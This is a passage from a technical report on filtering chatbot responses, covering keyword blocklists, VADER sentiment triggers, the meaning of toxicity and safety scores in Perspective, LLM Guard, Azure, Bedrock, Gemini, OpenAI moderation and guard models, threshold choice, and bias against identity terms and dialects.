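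The usual remedy is a segmenter, a program that divides the text into words before matching. Segmenters also make mistakes, especially with names and new slang. Short entries are the most likely to match by accident. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of how planted web pages mislead AI recommendations, used substring matching to find brand names in models' answers. About 19% of the genuine brands in its Chinese data had names of exactly two characters, so the team separately checked for collisions with ordinary words.

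Disguised spelling makes the problem worse because many Chinese characters sound alike, so writers can swap one for another. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) tested a method that restores toxic words disguised this way. When the method accepted every candidate match with a toxic lexicon, its precision on one dataset was 9.74%. When a language model screened the candidates first, precision rose to 90.41% and recall fell slightly. A chatbot filter that matches by sound would also produce many accidental matches, although the test did not use chatbot responses.

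### Commercial word filters

The main products differ in how they match text and in what happens after a match. The details come from AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner* and two Microsoft guides. Azure's blocklists for its hosted models can act on a response directly, while Microsoft's separate Azure AI Content Safety service reports matches to the customer's own program.

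| Product | Match rule | Limits | Action on a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock word filters | Exact match, plus an optional profanity list | 10,000 custom entries of up to three words | Replace it with a set message, or only report the match |
| Azure blocklists for hosted models | Exact match or a regular expression | 10,000 entries per list, up to 1,000 characters each | Cut it off at the match |
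| Azure AI Content Safety blocklists | Listed words and phrases | 10,000 entries across all lists, up to 128 characters each | Report the match |
| LLM Guard BanSubstrings | Substring or whole word, with optional case sensitivity | None stated | Flag it, or replace the term with "[REDACT]" |

A regular expression is a pattern that can match many strings, such as any 16 digits in a row. It is useful for finding account numbers and different forms of a word. Bedrock's word filter accepts only literal words and phrases. BanSubstrings can be set to match only when every string on its list is present.

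The label "exact match" leaves unclear whether "idiot" matches "idiots" or "moron" matches "oxymoron". Testing a product on the six sentences above would answer both questions in a few minutes. AWS continually updates its profanity list, so the error rates of a service that uses it can change even when the company running the service has edited nothing.

The action should depend on why the term is on the list. Masking a codename removes the problem and keeps the rest of the answer, but masking "moron" in the first sample sentence still leaves an obvious insult. Bedrock's report-only setting lets an operator test a new entry on live responses and count its mistakes before using it to remove anything.

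### Measured error rates

Keyword filters are common, but few studies published in 2025 and 2026 measure their errors on AI responses. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested a guard for a system that drafts email replies, using 29 labelled drafts. The guard had 73% precision, 69% recall and a 31% false positive rate, which implies that it caught 11 of 16 violations and blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts.

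The guard missed a bank account number in lower case, a card number with dots between the digits, and promises whose wording wasn't on the list, such as "we'll guarantee". It also wrongly blocked an order reference and an invoice number that looked like card numbers. Better normalization would have caught the bank account and card numbers. Card numbers contain a check digit, and about nine in ten arbitrary numbers would fail that check, so adding it would prevent many of the false matches. Neither change would catch the reworded promises.

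These rates are a poor guide to live traffic, because the team wrote many of the drafts to defeat the guard. The sample is also small. There were 4 errors in 13 clean drafts, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 13% to 58%.

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, ran a larger test on 652 whole conversations, rather than on AI responses alone. Half of the conversations were harmful. A keyword filter with terms such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse" had 95% precision but only 32% recall. The guard model Llama Guard had 98% precision and 50% recall, while NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which used a general language model to judge the text, had 82% and 93%. The keyword filter's results imply a false positive rate of about 1.7%. If only 1% of conversations were harmful, the same filter's precision would be about 16%.

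Other published figures do not measure the keyword list alone. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, combines a keyword engine with trained classifiers and reports 94% accuracy for the whole guard. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares a blocklist of sexual terms, used to clean training data, with three guard models and reports agreement with a kappa between 0.25 and 0.50. Some of the disagreement arises because the guard models also screen for hate, crime and privacy violations. An operator who needs an error rate for a keyword list on responses will have to measure it on the service's own test set.

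### When a list is the right tool

Keyword lists have the advantage of speed. Aho–Corasick's running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) could use it to search trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). A chatbot's response is at most a few thousand tokens, so checking it against a list adds almost no delay.

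A list also gives the same result every time for the same text, and every removal can be traced to an entry that someone can correct or delete. A classifier's score rarely shows what to fix. In the email test, the guard's stated reasons were all correct, even though many of its decisions were wrong.

Outsiders rarely get this benefit. Veale points out that companies keep their lists secret because anyone who knows the entries can avoid them. An outside auditor can still try a dictionary's worth of words, as the critic did with Coca-Cola's filter, although an AI service's own refusals would complicate the results.

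The argument against keyword lists is that they block harmless uses of listed words and miss insults made of ordinary words. Both errors remained in the six sentences. WordFilter would pass a sentence that called an entire ethnic group a vulgar name, because Kazemi left general vulgarity off the list. Adding words to a list catches more insults but also blocks more harmless text, as "igloo" and "taco" showed.

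A basic list can prevent some serious failures. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to repeat racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Veale argues that even a naive filter would have caught the slurs. For a secret codename, or a slur that has no acceptable use on a particular service, a list is more reliable than a classifier because it doesn't have to estimate a probability. But it catches only the listed string, so a filter that blocks "Project Heron" will still allow a response that describes the project as "the folding phone due in March".

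## Using a sentiment score as a trigger

A sentiment score can also come from a word list, but no single word on the list triggers a removal. A program adds up the positive and negative words in a response, and the filter removes the response if the total is low enough. The filter could therefore catch an unpleasant reply that contains no banned word. But it also removes kind or useful replies about sad subjects, and it passes harmful ones written in a pleasant tone.

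### How VADER turns words into a score

LLM Guard, the open-source toolkit that includes Protect AI's Sentiment Scanner, scores each response with VADER, a free program for scoring short texts. To build VADER's word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 entries that had a non-zero average and on which the raters broadly agreed. A word's average rating is its valence, which is 3.1 for "great", 1.9 for "good", −1.5 for "sucks" and −2.5 for "horrible". The raters saw each word without any context.

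The program then adjusts the valences for the surrounding text. The version in LLM Guard follows these rules, according to Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

- A negation such as "not" or "without" in the three preceding words multiplies the valence by −0.74, so "not good" counts as −1.41.
- An intensifier such as "very" strengthens the next word by 0.293, and a word such as "slightly" weakens it by the same amount.
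- Capitals strengthen a word by 0.733 if the rest of the text is not in capitals.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292.
- Words before "but" count half, and words after it count one and a half times.

The last step squeezes the sum of the adjusted valences, x, into the range from −1 to 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A sum of −4 gives a score of −4 / √31, or about −0.72. *Rules for sentiment classification* (O'Connor, 2020) reprints an example from the VADER paper: "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." Here "great" counts as 1.55 and "horrible" as −3.75, so the sum is −2.2 and the score is −0.49.

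A trained sentiment classifier learns from examples instead of using a word list. Its developers give a model thousands of texts that people have labelled positive or negative, and the model learns which wording goes with each label. It can pick up meanings that depend on context, but its score tends to reflect its confidence in a label rather than the strength of the feeling. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Flair, a trained tool, gave the sentence "You're white" a score of 0.9994 out of 1. VADER gave it 0, which seems more accurate for a neutral statement.

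VADER sorts tweets by tone very well. Hutto and Gilbert report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 for labelling tweets as positive, neutral or negative, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. But a chatbot's response may be fifty times as long as a tweet, and VADER adds valences without dividing by length. A sentence whose valences sum to −0.1 scores −0.03. A response made of forty such sentences sums to −4 and scores −0.72, although its tone is no worse. The VaderSentiment documentation page *About the Scoring* describes the score as a measure for a given sentence.

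Two details of the code cause two more problems in long texts. The "but" rule uses the first "but" in the whole response, so one in the opening paragraph increases the weight of everything after it. The program also finds a word's position by looking for its first appearance, so it negates either every use of the word or none, depending on the first. The code scores "Monday is not good for a call. Tuesday is good." at −0.59 because it negates both uses of "good". The rules as described would give 0.13. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids all three problems.

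### Where operators set the threshold

Protect AI's demonstration program for the scanner starts with a threshold of −0.5, while the sample code uses 0. The cutoff for negative sentiment also varies elsewhere, from −0.5 in VADER's documentation to −0.05 in Squirro's *VaderSentiment*, a component for classifying documents.

Under the formula, each of these settings allows little negative wording. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a sum of about −2.24, so a response that calls the traffic "horrible" and has no other listed word scores −0.54 and fails. A score of −0.05 corresponds to a sum of −0.19. At a threshold of 0, a response with a single mildly negative word fails if nothing positive offsets it.

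The table applies two of these thresholds to four short responses. The valences of "great" and "good" come from Hutto and Gilbert. Those of "sorry" (−0.3), "death" (−2.9), "killed" (−3.5) and "war" (−2.9) are illustrative.

| Response | Sum | Score | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence: "I was sorry to hear of your father's death." | −3.2 | −0.64 | Removes | Removes |
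| History: "The soldiers killed everyone in the village on the last day of the war." | −6.4 | −0.86 | Removes | Removes |
| Scam: "Great news! Reply with your card number and PIN to collect your refund." | 3.39 | 0.66 | Shows | Shows |
| Polite insult: "For someone from your country, this is a good essay." | 1.9 | 0.44 | Shows | Shows |

The filter gets all four texts wrong at both settings. No other threshold would sort them correctly, because both harmful texts score higher than both acceptable ones. A threshold high enough to block the scam would also block the other three.

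Vendors' own examples have the same weakness. OxideShield's *Sentiment Guard*, a similar product, gives "I hate everything about this terrible product" as an example of text it blocks. That is an ordinary complaint, and a chatbot might well write it if a user asked for help writing a negative review.

Protect AI no longer maintains LLM Guard, as Cankurt notes in *LLM Guard*, but the package still installs. A fork described in PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* keeps the Sentiment Scanner. The last official release, in May 2025, changed how the toolkit calculates its risk score, according to Protect AI's *Changelog*. Scores logged before and after that upgrade may therefore not be comparable.

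### Negative wording and harm

The argument for a sentiment trigger is that hostile people use negative words and that tone is harder to disguise than a slur. Scoring is also fast, taking about 0.2 milliseconds or less for a short text in Protect AI's benchmark. Studies of social media partly support this argument, but none of those below measured a chatbot's responses.

*Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury, 2018) scored comments from Reddit and Wikipedia discussion pages with a combination of three sentiment lexicons. The correlation between sentiment and toxicity ranged from −0.20 to −0.40, depending on the dataset and the scoring method. More toxic comments tended to be more negative, but even at the strongest correlation, sentiment accounts for only about 16% of the variation in toxicity.

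They then added sentiment to a neural network that already detected toxic comments. Accuracy on ordinary text rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The largest of these gains is about 16 comments in a test set of roughly 3,200. When the researchers disguised toxic words, for instance by replacing "kill" with "kilt", adding sentiment raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points. A chatbot rarely disguises its own words, so the gains on ordinary text are probably the better guide for a response filter.

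Many of the lexicons' errors came from insults. None of the lexicons included "nut job" or "fruitcake", and "gay" counted as positive, so some messages that used it as an insult scored as positive. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury expected fraudsters and sexual groomers to use positive wording to lure victims, but they did not test this.

*Catching Stray Balls* (2025), a study of football posts, found that hateful posts had more negative sentiment scores than ordinary ones, with a Cliff's delta of −0.5. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen hateful post scored lower than a randomly chosen ordinary post about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For obscene posts, the figure was about 65%. The study suggests using sentiment as a supplementary signal, which is a much weaker claim than saying that sentiment can decide whether to remove a post.

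*Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) found that about 75% of Dutch racist posts and 65% of misogynist posts from incel forums scored negative. A filter that removed all negative text would have missed the other 25% and 35%. Its precision would depend on how much acceptable text is also negative. If it caught 75 of the 100 prohibited responses in the earlier example and wrongly removed only a tenth of the 9,900 acceptable ones (990 responses), its precision would be 7%.

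Negative wording is common in acceptable text because it often expresses something other than hostility. *Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages* (2024), a study of online comments on world events, found that negative sentiment was strongly related to fear and sadness. The German comments combined relatively high negative sentiment with low anger. People also ask chatbots about things that frighten or sadden them, such as an illness or a death, and a good answer usually has to mention these directly.

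### Scores that differ by dialect and subject

Sentiment tools can also score the same meaning differently in different dialects. Resende and colleagues tested three sentiment tools and three toxicity tools on African American English, using tweets, YouTube reviews and two sets of interviews. Most tools scored text with more African American English expressions as more negative or more toxic in most settings, even after the researchers controlled for grammar and subject. The effect was stronger in the online text than in the interviews.

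For example, Flair scored "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at 0.98 and an African American English version of it at −0.73. A filter with a threshold of 0 would show the first and remove the second. This could affect a chatbot that edits song lyrics or replies in the user's own dialect.

VADER scored both versions 0, along with the other four sentences in that comparison. That is fairer than Flair's result, but the operator learns nothing about the sentences when they all score 0. Word lists can also be biased. TextBlob, another list-based tool, scored "You're white" at 0 and "You're black" at −0.17.

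Sentiment dictionaries can also score a text as negative because of its subject. In the 2018 hate-speech study, many of them gave "apartheid" a negative score, so they marked neutral South African political posts as negative. In the study's tweets about Orania, an Afrikaner town that admits only white residents, those defending the town were less often negative than those attacking it, so a sentiment trigger would probably have removed more of the criticism than of the defence.

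### Uses that fit the evidence

A sentiment score is most useful when the rule is about tone. If a shop wants its chatbot to sound friendly, a curt or gloomy reply breaks the rule even if it harms nobody. Protect AI similarly describes the scanner's purpose as keeping interactions constructive and positive. The shop could have the model rewrite a low-scoring reply so that the customer still gets an answer.

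Even a tone check has to be adjusted to the business. An insurer's chatbot has to discuss deaths and accidents, so the insurer could set the valences of those words to 0. Adding new words takes more work. VaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* recommends having ten people rate each one independently, as Hutto and Gilbert did. The lexicon file also records how much the raters disagreed about each word, but the program doesn't use this to calculate scores.

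Sentiment scores can also help to choose responses for human review. If reviewers read the lowest-scoring 1% each week, a false alarm takes a minute of their time, and the user still gets an answer. Reviewers should also read a random sample, because the scam and the polite insult would never appear among the lowest scores.

### Testing whether sentiment adds anything

A toxicity classifier may already capture most of what a sentiment score would add. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) added short sentences to texts and measured how a toxicity classifier's probability changed. Very negative sentences with no other significant information raised the probability of the toxic label by 0.22 on average, while neutral and positive sentences raised it by 0.01 or less. An average increase would move a harmless text from 0.35 to 0.57, above the 0.5 default of LLM Guard's toxicity scanner. A separate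 sentiment trigger would penalize the same wording a second time.

A fair test of a sentiment trigger compares adding it to a toxicity filter with lowering the filter's threshold until it wrongly removes the same number of acceptable responses. Counting the extra prohibited responses the trigger catches is not enough, because any additional trigger, even a random one, can catch a few more. Suppose the toxicity filter catches 90 of 100 prohibited responses and wrongly removes 198 acceptable ones, and adding the sentiment trigger raises these figures to 93 and 498. If lowering the toxicity threshold instead catches 95 prohibited responses with the same 498 wrongful removals, the sentiment trigger is the worse choice.

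Sentiment may still be useful as a small adjustment to the toxicity score. To check this, the operator can fit a logistic regression to half of the labelled responses, where p is the probability that a response is prohibited:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × toxicity + c × sentiment

The operator then fits the same model without the sentiment term and compares the two on the other half, again at equal false positive rates. If c is close to 0, or if the two models perform equally well, the sentiment term adds too little to be worth keeping.

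A small difference between the two models may be due to chance. Suppose the model with sentiment catches 12 prohibited responses that the other misses, and misses 8 that the other catches. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. The test set also needs bleak but acceptable responses, such as condolences and accounts of war, and prohibited ones in a friendly tone. Without them, sentiment will look more useful than it is.

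## What toxicity and safety scores measure

A toxicity or safety classifier learns from whole texts that people have labelled, so it can treat a condolence and an insult differently even when both contain negative words. Its output is usually a number between 0 and 1. A threshold such as 0.7 that works for one tool may not work for another, because the same number can mean different things. Some services, for example, grade how bad a text is rather than how likely it is to be bad.

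### Four meanings of 0.7

The table compares four tools. LLM Guard and Azure appeared earlier. Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a free service that scores online comments. OpenGuardrails is an open-source filtering platform built around a guard model.

| Scale | Example | Meaning of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers | Perspective API, as Jigsaw describes it | About 7 in 10 readers would call the text toxic |
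| Probability of a label | LLM Guard's Toxicity Scanner | The classifier is 70% confident in the label "toxic" |
| Severity grade | Azure AI Content Safety | None, because the grades are whole numbers from 0 to 7 |
| Probability of a word | OpenGuardrails | "Unsafe" gets 70% of the probability shared between "safe" and "unsafe" |

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw presents the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment this way. A higher score would then mean that more readers object to the comment, but it would not mean that the insult is worse.

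Readers often disagree about what is toxic, so a score that predicted how they would split would be useful. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated. But in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that its scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a share found on hardly any real service.

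The scaling matters a great deal if an operator reads the score as a probability. Suppose a score s is accurate on the half-toxic dataset. On a service where the prevalence of toxic text is π, the probability that a text with this score is toxic is:

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has about a 2.3% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.97 has only about a 25% chance.

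The definition also leaves out much of what a chatbot operator may want to remove. Instructions for poisoning someone could get a low toxicity score if they are not rude. Changing the threshold cannot fix this mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

The second scale, in LLM Guard, is a classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. Protect AI uses a model called unbiased-toxic-roberta, which sorts text into toxic and non-toxic. A text the model labels toxic with 90% confidence scores 0.9, and one it labels non-toxic with 90% confidence scores 0.1.

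A score that predicts the share of readers who would call a remark toxic differs from one that predicts the majority label, even when both tools work perfectly. Suppose six in ten people would call a remark toxic. The ideal score on the first scale is 0.6, but a classifier trained on majority votes should give the remark a score close to 1, because the majority label is "toxic". A threshold of 0.7 would remove the remark only on the second scale.

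A severity grade measures how harmful a text is, not how certain the classifier is. Microsoft's *Harm categories* gives "I hate cats" as an example of level 0 for hate, "I hate you" as level 2 and a statement that everyone in an identity group is ugly as level 4. Level 5 includes dehumanizing people and denying historical events, and levels 6 and 7 include calls for violence. A classifier may be almost certain that "I hate you" belongs at level 2. Dividing the level by 7 would put level 5 at 0.71, but that number doesn't measure how likely the classifier is to be right.

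Customers can also ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which rounds each odd level down. A text that scores 5 on the full scale would then score 4, so a filter set to act at level 5 would miss it unless the operator lowered the setting to 4.

### From two raw scores to a probability

The fourth scale comes from how language models choose words. Before writing a word, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A guard model's verdict is the first word it writes, so the filter needs only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" at that point. It applies the exponential function to make both positive, then divides the result for "unsafe" by the total:

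p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a logit of 2 and "safe" has a logit of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and p is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(z_unsafe) gives an equivalent version:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(z_safe − z_unsafe))

So only the difference between the logits matters, and logits of 5 and 4 would also give 0.73. Equal logits give 0.5.

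The formula uses only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". If a model gave "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 1% and other words the remaining 97%, p would still be 0.67. A model trained to answer with one of the two labels should rarely give other words this much probability, but an operator who asks a general chatbot model for a verdict should check the combined probability of the two words.

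*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) compares this probability with an adjustable threshold to decide whether a response passes. The operator can send a threshold and a list of prohibited categories with each request, so a children's app and a publisher of crime novels could share one guard model. Wang and Li suggest thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The response in the example, at 0.73, fails at all three. If "unsafe" leads by only half a point, p is 0.62 and the response passes only at 0.7. If "unsafe" trails by half a point, p is 0.38 and the response fails only at 0.3.

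The names of these settings can be confusing. Wang and Li call 0.3 "low" because it is the lowest threshold, but it removes the most text. They also describe the filter in terms of sensitivity, where "high" means acting on weaker evidence, so a low threshold means high sensitivity.

Some guard models offer less fine control. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard writes out a verdict and has a middle category, "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe. In Wang and Li's tests of the largest version on English prompts, strict mode had an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 on the Aegis dataset and 68.9 on ToxicChat. Loose mode scored 76.0 on Aegis and 82.8 on ToxicChat. The better setting depended on how strictly each dataset's creators had defined "unsafe", so even a well-made score reflects somebody's definition, which may differ from the operator's.

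### The end of Perspective API

Perspective was still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December. Jigsaw has accepted no new usage requests since February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service of this kind.

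Operators who depend on Perspective need a new threshold as well as a new classifier. Until Perspective closes, they can score a sample of their own responses with both it and the new classifier and compare which ones each would remove. Afterward, they can use Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets.

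Even within Perspective, a threshold may not have kept the same meaning over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a fixed number. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A filter could therefore have become much more lenient after a retraining, even if its operator changed nothing.

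### Likelihood and severity in the cloud services

The large cloud services mostly report grades such as Low and High instead of a numeric score. The grades describe the likelihood of harm in some products and its severity in others, and the two can differ. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives the example of friendly insults, which may have a high probability of counting as harassment but a low severity. A medical or historical discussion of violence may have a low probability of being harmful but a high severity.

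| Service | What it filters by | Default for responses | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-hosted models | Severity | Removes Medium and High | Low |
| Amazon Bedrock | Likelihood | Medium strength in the console, according to a third party | High |
| Gemini API | Likelihood | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Block most |
| Google's Agent Platform | Likelihood, with severity as an option | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Block low and above |
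| OpenAI moderation | Likelihood | Returns scores and removes nothing | The developer's choice |

Microsoft says Azure's default filter covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and responses. The setting is the lowest severity level that the filter removes, so Low removes the most content. Microsoft labels Low the "least restrictive setting" in its guide to severity levels, but the description beside it shows the opposite.

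Bedrock's setting names have the opposite meaning to Azure's. According to AWS, Low refers to the strength of the filter, so it removes only text that the classifier considers harmful with high confidence. High also removes text with medium and low confidence. Anyone who copies the setting "Low" from Azure to Bedrock therefore replaces the strictest filter with the weakest active one. The default in the table comes from *Policy*, a guide by the cloud management software company Turbot, so customers should check the setting in their own account.

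Microsoft's severity grades for violence list historical references to genocide that do not endorse it as Medium, which the default setting removes, but they also list history and education among the safe contexts. A neutral answer about the Holocaust could fit either description, so schools and museums that use Azure should include such answers in their test set to see how the classifier grades them.

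The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, even though many people would consider the second more severe.

The Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, can return and use both scores. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a method that blocks a response when either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen grade. Read literally, this rule blocks everything that probability alone would block, including the historical discussion in the earlier example, and may block more. The two scores also have different cut-offs. In one sample output, a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31 both count as MEDIUM.

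Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default method. The guide lists the method that uses both scores, while the *SafetySetting* reference page lists probability alone, so it is safer to set the method explicitly. Neither the OFF setting nor BLOCK_NONE removes anything, but only BLOCK_NONE returns the ratings, which a team can use in an audit to see what a filter would have done.

OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories, and OpenAI leaves removal to the developer. It describes each score as the model's confidence that the text belongs to the category. An older version of the documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said not to interpret the scores as probabilities. The service can also flag content that scores below 0.5. In another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation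 values*, a developer reported an image that was flagged for violence with a score of 0.35.

A high score can be correct and still be a poor reason to remove a response. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The sentence about soldiers killing everyone in a village, which the sentiment filter wrongly removed, fits that definition, so a perfect classifier would give it a score near 1 even though it is ordinary history. OpenAI also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

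A threshold of 0.7 is also not equally reliable across the 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.95 for sexual content, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference may come from how common each category was in the test data, but a developer who sets one threshold for all 13 should still expect different error rates. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and tells developers that rules based on the scores may need adjusting.

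### Sentence, response or conversation

A score also depends on how much text the classifier reads at once. Suppose a filter scores these three responses in different ways:

| Response | One sentence at a time | Whole response | Response with its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes "You are worthless and everyone hates you", then explains how to report a bully | The quotation looks abusive | Acceptable | Acceptable |
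| A long, friendly summary of a speech, with one sentence that demeans immigrants in the summary's own voice | The sentence stands out | The friendly text may hide it | The friendly text may hide it |
| "Yes, twice that amount would be enough", in reply to a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog | Harmless | Harmless | Prohibited |

IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a filter of the first kind. The filter splits a model's output into sentences, scores each one for hate, abuse and profanity, and replaces the flagged text with a short notice if the score reaches the threshold. IBM says the classifier assesses each word, how the words relate to each other and the context of the sentence, but doesn't specify how much surrounding text this context includes. An operator should therefore test the filter on answers like the one in the first row, where only the neighbouring sentences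 show that the abuse is a quotation.

Scoring by sentence also makes long responses more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose each acceptable sentence has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. A 5-sentence response then has a 0.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 40-sentence response has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). Real errors tend to cluster in responses about difficult subjects, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a false positive rate measured on short responses will underestimate the rate for a service that writes long ones. A false alarm does less damage if the filter replaces only the flagged sentence and the rest still makes sense.

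LLM Guard's Toxicity Scanner has a sentence mode and a full-text mode. The default threshold of 0.5 has a different effect in each, so an operator who switches modes should measure the error rates again.

A toxicity score may cover only part of the text submitted. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored just the first 501 characters of each input, about 80 words of English, and that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit. An operator who submitted whole chatbot responses would have got a score for the opening paragraph and might have assumed that the rest was clean. Operators can check for such a limit by putting the same prohibited sentence at the start, in the middle and at the end of a long acceptable response and comparing the scores.

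Some filters deliberately exclude other parts of the output. AWS's *Create your guardrail* states that Bedrock's content filters exclude reasoning content, which some models write before their answer. If a service shows this content to users, they see text that the filter has not scored.

Only a filter that checks the prompt along with the response can catch the third response in the table. But including the prompt means that a harmful question can raise the score of a harmless answer. In earlier tests, guard models flagged about a third of the exchanges in which the model had refused. A harmful question can also affect later messages. IBM offers a second filter, Granite Guardian, which checks the complete chat history but works only on user input. IBM warns that once this filter has flagged one message, every later message fails the check. A response filter that used the history in the same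 way could block the rest of a conversation after a single harmful question.

### Identity words and dialects

The best-known fault of toxicity scores is that they can rise when a text merely mentions a group of people. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, published in 2018, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Training data can produce this link without anyone intending it. Suppose people label 10,000 comments and mark 1,000 of them as toxic. The word "gay" appears in 60 toxic comments and 40 acceptable ones, because many of the people who used it were insulting someone. So 60% of the comments with the word are toxic, compared with 10% overall. A classifier that learns to raise the score for "gay" will make better predictions on this data, but it will also give a higher toxicity score to a friendly sentence that contains the word.

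Adding acceptable comments that contain a word can weaken its link to toxicity. With another 500 of them, only 60 of 600 comments containing the word would be toxic, and the word would no longer predict much. Jigsaw ran a public competition to find ways of reducing the bias, which Hartmann and colleagues consider rare openness for a commercial provider. LLM Guard's classifier comes from Detoxify, a family of open models trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. The "unbiased" in the classifier's name refers to the effort to reduce bias, but Detoxify's documentation still warns of bias against vulnerable minorities and says the models score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

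Dialects can also score high because annotators misunderstand them. An annotator who doesn't speak African American English may read an ordinary expression as rude and label it toxic, and the classifier learns the mistake. Studies from 2019 and 2021 found this bias in academic classifiers, and others found that Perspective scored the dialect too high. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure how much Perspective overscores the dialect but cannot explain why, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or exactly what they did.

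The same tools can also be too lenient. In a 2021 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A filter with a threshold between those values would remove the English version and show the Hindi one.

More recent results suggest that these problems persist, though the results provide little evidence about chatbot responses. Research from 2025 found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A 2025 audit found that Perspective missed much of the hate directed at marginalized groups, particularly when it was implicit. For language models, the false alarm in Hu's test about coming out to one's parents is only one example, so it can't establish an error rate for a group.

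OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that its moderation models may still be biased towards some demographic attributes. To reduce this bias, it wrote sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labelled a sentence hateful if the subject was an identity group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version raised its average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This shows better detection of hate, but not necessarily fewer false alarms about minorities. The sample sentences teach a model that "black" can describe a blanket, but they include no friendly or neutral statements about people.

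Sometimes the scale itself is biased. Microsoft's level 2 for hate includes both "I hate you" and text that describes identity groups positively or defends them. Azure's Low setting removes both, so it could block a response supporting disabled workers even when the classifier has graded it correctly under Microsoft's definition.

An operator can test for bias by changing only the group named in an acceptable response and running the filter on both versions. "My neighbour is Muslim and bakes bread on Sundays" should get the same decision as the same sentence with "Lutheran". Suppose that in 200 such pairs the filter removes only the Muslim version 14 times and only the Lutheran version 3 times. If the filter were equally likely to remove either version, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. To test for dialect bias, people who speak the dialect need to write the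 second version, because swapping words isn't enough.

The test should count removals as well as compare scores. At a threshold of 0.5, a score increase from 0.45 to 0.55 gets a response removed, but an equal increase from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect. A filter that looks fair at one threshold can therefore be unfair at another, so the operator has to repeat the comparison whenever the threshold changes.

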